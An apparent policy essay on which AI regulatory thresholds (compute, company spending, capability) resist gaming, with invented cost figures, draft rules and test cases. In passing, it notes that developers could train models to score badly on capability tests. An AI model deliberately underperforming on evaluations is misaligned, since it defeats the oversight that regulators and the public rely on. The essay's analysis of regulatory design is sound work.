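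## Which threshold rules are hardest to game, and what do they cost?

A company that cares only about money will split its records when the compliance cost it saves exceeds the cost of splitting plus the penalty it can expect to pay:

S > C + p × F

S is the saving, C the cost of splitting, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Take some invented figures. If a company would save $10 million, splitting costs $2 million and the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing, splitting stops paying only when the penalty reaches

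(10 − 2) / 0.5 = $16 million

With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to reach $80 million.

This assumes that the company keeps its saving even if the regulator catches it. If a company that is caught also has to do the work it skipped, it saves the $10 million only half the time, and a penalty of $6 million is enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly matter in this example, because one such penalty would reduce the company's expected gain only from $8 million to $7.5 million.

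If the law allows the split, there is no penalty, and only the cost of splitting can deter the company. That makes the wording of the rule at least as important as the size of the fine. A company may only have to rename something to avoid a loose rule, but to avoid a tight one it has to sell a subsidiary, wait two years or accept a weaker model, any of which could cost more than $10 million.

| Design choice | What it blocks | What it misses | Who bears the cost |
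|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up compute across a model's lineage | Training in stages; hidden teacher models | Extra computation at the time of use | Developers that build on older models and lack their records |
| Adding up records across a corporate group | Dividing work among subsidiaries | Independent partners and minority investors | Small AI firms with large owners |
| Rolling look-back window | Moving records past the new year | Slow, steady activity | Companies with one unusually busy spell |
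| Minimum gap before a clock restarts | Token pauses | Pauses slightly longer than the minimum | Operators whose users soon return for an unrelated reason |
| Fixed baseline | A long series of small updates | Dangers that the chosen measure doesn't cover | Developers that update often |
| Several alternative triggers | Shifting work to whatever one measure ignores | Activity that stays low on every measure | Companies that exceed one measure for a harmless reason |
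| Duties that rise in steps | Stopping just below one expensive threshold | Splitting into very small parts | Companies that would otherwise have no duties |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Arrangements that the drafters didn't foresee | Purposes that nobody can prove | Companies that plan openly around the rule |
| Power to designate | Capable models below every threshold | Models the regulator hasn't heard of | Developers that can't predict the decision |

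### Adding up by lineage and by company

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models from which its weights or training data derive. The state laws count earlier training of the same weights but apparently leave out a separate teacher model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count the teacher too, along with versions the developer trained and then discarded. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the unpublished cost of training R1, the stronger model that helped teach V3.

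The paper exempts open models and data that a developer gets free from somebody else, because often nobody can find out how much compute went into them, and everyone else can use them anyway. But a developer could then train a base model with 80 units of compute, publish it, add 40 more units and count only the 40. The paper therefore suggests that regulators still count a developer's own open releases from, for example, the six months before the new project began.

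A developer could instead wait seven months, but it would lose that time and give its base model to every competitor, which seems a fairly large sacrifice to save 80 units. The paper also defines "developer" to include companies in a formal partnership, since otherwise one partner could publish the half-trained model for another to finish. Partners with only an informal understanding could still do this.

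Lineage can't cover everything that one model contributes to another. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a large model that helps discover a more efficient design. The developer then uses that design to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. The new model has none of the old model's weights or data, but might not exist without the old model. You could extend lineage to ideas, but then somebody would have to decide how much of the discovery to credit to the old model and how much to the engineers.

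Adding up by corporate group raises a simpler problem: how much ownership makes a company part of the group. If a law sets the threshold at 25%, investors can stop at 24.9%. If it uses "control" instead, investors can't be sure how large a stake counts, including honest investors who aren't trying to avoid the rule.

### Windows, gaps and baselines

If the limit is 100 units a year, a company that uses 60 in December and 60 in January stays within it under a calendar-year rule but exceeds it under a rule covering any 12 consecutive months. The calendar-year rule would even allow 200 units over those two months, 100 in each.

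A rolling 12-month window with a limit of 100 units still lets a company use 8 units every month, which is 96 in any 12 months and 192 over two years. Extending the window to 24 months would catch this, but if the limit stays at 100, it also halves the steady rate that the rule allows. Part of the apparent resistance to gaming then comes from the lower threshold. A company's status can also change in any month under a rolling window, so the rule needs monthly accounts and probably a grace period.

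A minimum gap works best when waiting would hurt whoever wants to evade the rule. If delaying a new model by a month would cost its developer $30 million in lost sales, a 30-day gap is more than enough to deter the developer from evading a rule that costs $10 million to obey. A minimum gap is much weaker against a chatbot user, who loses nothing by pausing. The Greek rule on temporary contracts showed that the gap also needs to be longer than the breaks that occur in ordinary work.

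Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one stops small updates from adding up unnoticed, but only for the quality that the rule measures. A new version might have the same overall score but know far more about dangerous viruses.

### Several triggers and smaller steps

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, with crossing either one enough to trigger the requirements. Data generated by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data from human experts is expensive but takes almost none. A developer could lower one total by switching from one kind of data to the other, but lowering both would be harder. Each total also serves as a check on the other. For example, a developer that pays to use another company's model may not know how much compute that took, but it knows how much it paid.

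A rule with several triggers is harder to game when they are joined by "or" rather than "and". The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations *and* $100 million in compute costs, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either one. With "or", it would have had to stay below both. But each extra trigger joined by "or" can catch more harmless developers. If each of three triggers wrongly catches 5% of them, and the mistakes are independent, together they catch about 14%.

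Thresholds for particular fields can be easy to escape if they are loosely defined. The rescinded Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Pistillo and colleagues cite a warning that a model could be trained on all known protein sequences and still fall outside this category because most of its training data was something else.

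Duties that rise in steps reduce what a company can save at any one threshold. Suppose a rule imposes $10 million of duties at 100 units. A company with 110 units can avoid the full $10 million by moving 11 units elsewhere. If the rule instead adds $2 million of duties at each of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 units, the same move saves only $2 million, which is no more than splitting costs in this example. The company could still save the full $10 million if it could divide its work into six parts of about 18 units, so a stepped rule still needs an aggregation rule. A company with 30 units would also pay $2 million that it would not owe under the single threshold.

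The first threshold should therefore trigger only light duties. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure of risk justifies no more than that, and that stricter duties need either a better measure or a higher threshold. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in the United States in 2024, would have required registration and benchmark tests for models with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those with more.

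### Clauses for what the drafters didn't foresee

Regulators can use an anti-avoidance clause or a power to designate models to deal with arrangements that no formula covers. Designation seems more useful for AI because it depends on the resulting model, so the regulator doesn't need evidence of why the company acted, as it would under an anti-avoidance clause. The European Commission can consider a model's size, data, cost, energy use, test results and number of users, and the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer could keep its compute low through clever training, but it would find it much harder to keep its customer numbers low while selling a successful product.

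Neither helps much before release if the regulator doesn't know the model exists. Both work best alongside a low-burden reporting duty with a low threshold, so that the regulator has a list of models to consider.

### Two draft rules and seven developers

Here is a simple rule:

> A company must file a safety report on any model it trains with more than 100 units of compute in a calendar year.

And here is one designed to resist gaming:

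> 1. A developer must file a safety report on a model once the model's counted compute exceeds 100 units in any 24 consecutive months.
> 2. Counted compute includes all training that the developer, its affiliates and its formal partners do on the model and on any earlier model that supplied its weights or training data.
> 3. Counted compute excludes the training of models that an unrelated developer has published openly.
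> 4. If a developer divided its work mainly to stay below 100 units, the regulator may count the parts together.
> 5. The regulator may require a report on a model below 100 units if tests show that it is as capable as models above 100 units.

The seven developers in the table are invented. Unless the table says otherwise, all their training took place within one calendar year.

| Developer | What it did | Simple rule | Resistant rule |
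|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Trained one model with 120 units | 120: report | 120: report |
| Birch | Trained one model with 60 units in December and 60 in January | 60 and 60: no report | 120: report |
| Cedar | Had two subsidiaries train the same model, with 60 units each | 60 and 60: no report | 120: report |
| Dogwood | Trained a secret teacher with 90 units, then sold a student trained with 20 | 90 and 20: no report | 110: report |
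| Elm | Added 10 units to another company's open model of 95 | 10: no report | 10: no report |
| Fir | Trained a bus timetable translator with 5 units, partly on text from its own 98-unit model | 98 and 5: no report | 103: report |
| Gorse | Trained a model with 40 units and has it attempt each problem 1,000 times | 40: no report | 40: no report unless the regulator designates it |

The simple rule catches only Ash. The resistant rule also catches Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that any of them meant to avoid the threshold. Birch, for example, may simply have started training in December. None of these cases requires Clause 4, which is meant for cases like a developer selling a half-trained model to a friendly buyer, who finishes it and sells it back.

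Fir is the innocent developer the rule wrongly catches. Its translator is harmless, and nobody there was thinking about the threshold, but clause 2 adds all 98 units behind the model that wrote some of its training text. Counting only part of those units would spare Fir, but it would also let Dogwood argue over how much to count. It would be better to let Fir use a short test to show that its translator is far less capable than the models the rule is meant for. The test would be a burden on Fir, though, and would give other developers a reason to do badly on it deliberately.

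Elm is an example of the opposite mistake. It doesn't have to report, even though its model has had 105 units of training and may be far more capable than Fir's. The exemption for open models reduces the burden on thousands of small developers, but it also exempts Elm.

You can't conclude from the table that the resistant rule is four times as good, because I chose the cases to test its clauses.

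How often each case occurs in practice matters more. If 2 developers in 100 resemble Dogwood and 10 resemble Fir, the extra clauses catch 12 developers, most of them harmless. That is tolerable if those developers only have to file a short report, but not if they have to undergo a yearly audit.

### Should the rule count compute, companies or capabilities?

People who want to repair compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, stress that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but not a model's abilities or number of users. Heim and Koessler rate training compute "high" for difficulty of circumvention and capability tests "low to medium", because a developer can lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker. These 2024 ratings are a first attempt based on judgement, and later evidence on distillation and reasoning training probably makes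 the rating for compute too generous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that capability tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of, so it proposes using them to adjust the compute threshold but not to replace it.

The obvious way to game a compute rule is to get the same ability from compute the rule doesn't count. Counting training compute better can't fully solve this. According to *Beyond Training*, even the most detailed defence of the EU's threshold covers only training and leaves enforcement at the time of use an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also notes that the EU, the UK and the former American order all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

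Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. (Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.) Their sample rule applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Their best argument is that nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model. A covered company would regularly report any major new capability or danger in its models, however it divided them into versions. The rule would also cover risks that don't come from a single model, such as poor protection of trade secrets, or dozens of small models working together.

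They accept that a company might divide its research spending among several legal entities, but point to existing legal tools, such as "veil piercing", in which a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owners, and tests of common control from banking law. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier. These arguments are fairly convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for what counts as research. A company could describe work on its next model as product maintenance, or get computing power from an investor in exchange for shares. The sample rule also uses calendar years, so a company that spent $600 million in December and $600 million in January might not trigger it.

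The bigger problem is that a company below the spending threshold could build a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised Governor Gavin Newsom, warns that general measures of company size can miss small but important developers, such as DeepSeek. These measures can also catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI spending mostly avoids catching those companies, but it can still miss the small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers.

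The third option is to measure what a model can do, which is the closest of the three to what lawmakers are worried about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best across a wide range of tests. Splitting the training would not avoid a rule like this, because Dogwood's student would be covered if it was good enough, and so would Gorse's model if the test allowed it 1,000 attempts. Fir's translator would not be covered.

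A developer can game a threshold based on dangerous abilities by choosing easy tests, training the model to do badly on them, or not looking very hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that such a threshold would discourage companies from investigating their own models, which is a serious problem when the public depends on those investigations. Outside testers with a fixed number of attempts would help, but they can't test a model before it exists. If the definition moves with the state of the art, a model can leave the category by getting old, even though a model that could help somebody make a weapon last year presumably still can.

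These approaches can work together. Heim and Koessler would use both capability and compute thresholds, so they call the argument over which is better misguided. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest another combination, in which training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations would bring the whole company under the rule. This seems particularly hard to game, because a developer that has trained one such model can't escape the rule by making its next ten smaller. The rule wouldn't cover a developer that has never trained one, so the regulator would still need a power to designate.

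### What do these rules cost honest developers?

The resistant rule above needs five clauses where the simple one needs a sentence, and two of the five depend on the regulator's judgement. A developer planning a long project could reasonably object that it can't tell whether it will be covered. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports regulation of frontier AI, claims that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If that's right, it shows how designation can be used when there are no published standards. The regulator should have to publish its criteria and give reasons. It could also offer developers a binding answer in advance, which would benefit honest developers, though those with something to hide probably wouldn't ask for one.

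Two states with the same threshold could also count the same training run differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a run that fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. If one state counts the repeated part twice and the other counts it once, a model could be covered in only the first state.

The cost falls hardest on small developers because much of it is fixed. If tracking a model's lineage costs $500,000, that is 0.5% of a $100 million training run but half of a $1 million one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold affects only the few companies that can afford frontier training, and that it should rise over time so that smaller companies stay exempt. A rising threshold would protect small firms, but the rule would stop covering models that were still just as dangerous. A fixed threshold would keep covering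 those models but would reach smaller developers over time. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, a threshold that starts level with them will be a sixteenth of their compute two years later. The dispute over a 10²⁵ threshold is partly about whether it is worse to miss dangerous models or to burden small firms.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would reduce the burden by accepting reasonable estimates, as long as the developer explains them in an itemised report. It would also exempt work that only makes a model safer. That exemption gives developers another way to reclassify records, since much safety work also makes a model more useful. The paper would require a justification that an auditor can check, which a large company can write more easily than a small one.

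People who modify open models have perhaps the best complaint about a full lineage rule. It could make someone who spends $10,000 adapting a model responsible for a total that somebody else ran up, and they may have no way to find out what that total is. SB 1047 would have given modifiers their own threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million for changes to a model it already covered. A modifier could check both numbers against its own bills. But as in the chain of three modifiers, each company could stay below the threshold while nobody counts the total.

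Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open models may need a lower threshold for at least some duties, because other people can train them further and the developer can't take them back. This would shift the burden from the modifiers to the original developer, which knows how much compute it used and can test the model before release. But some developers would probably keep a model closed just to stay below the higher threshold for closed models.
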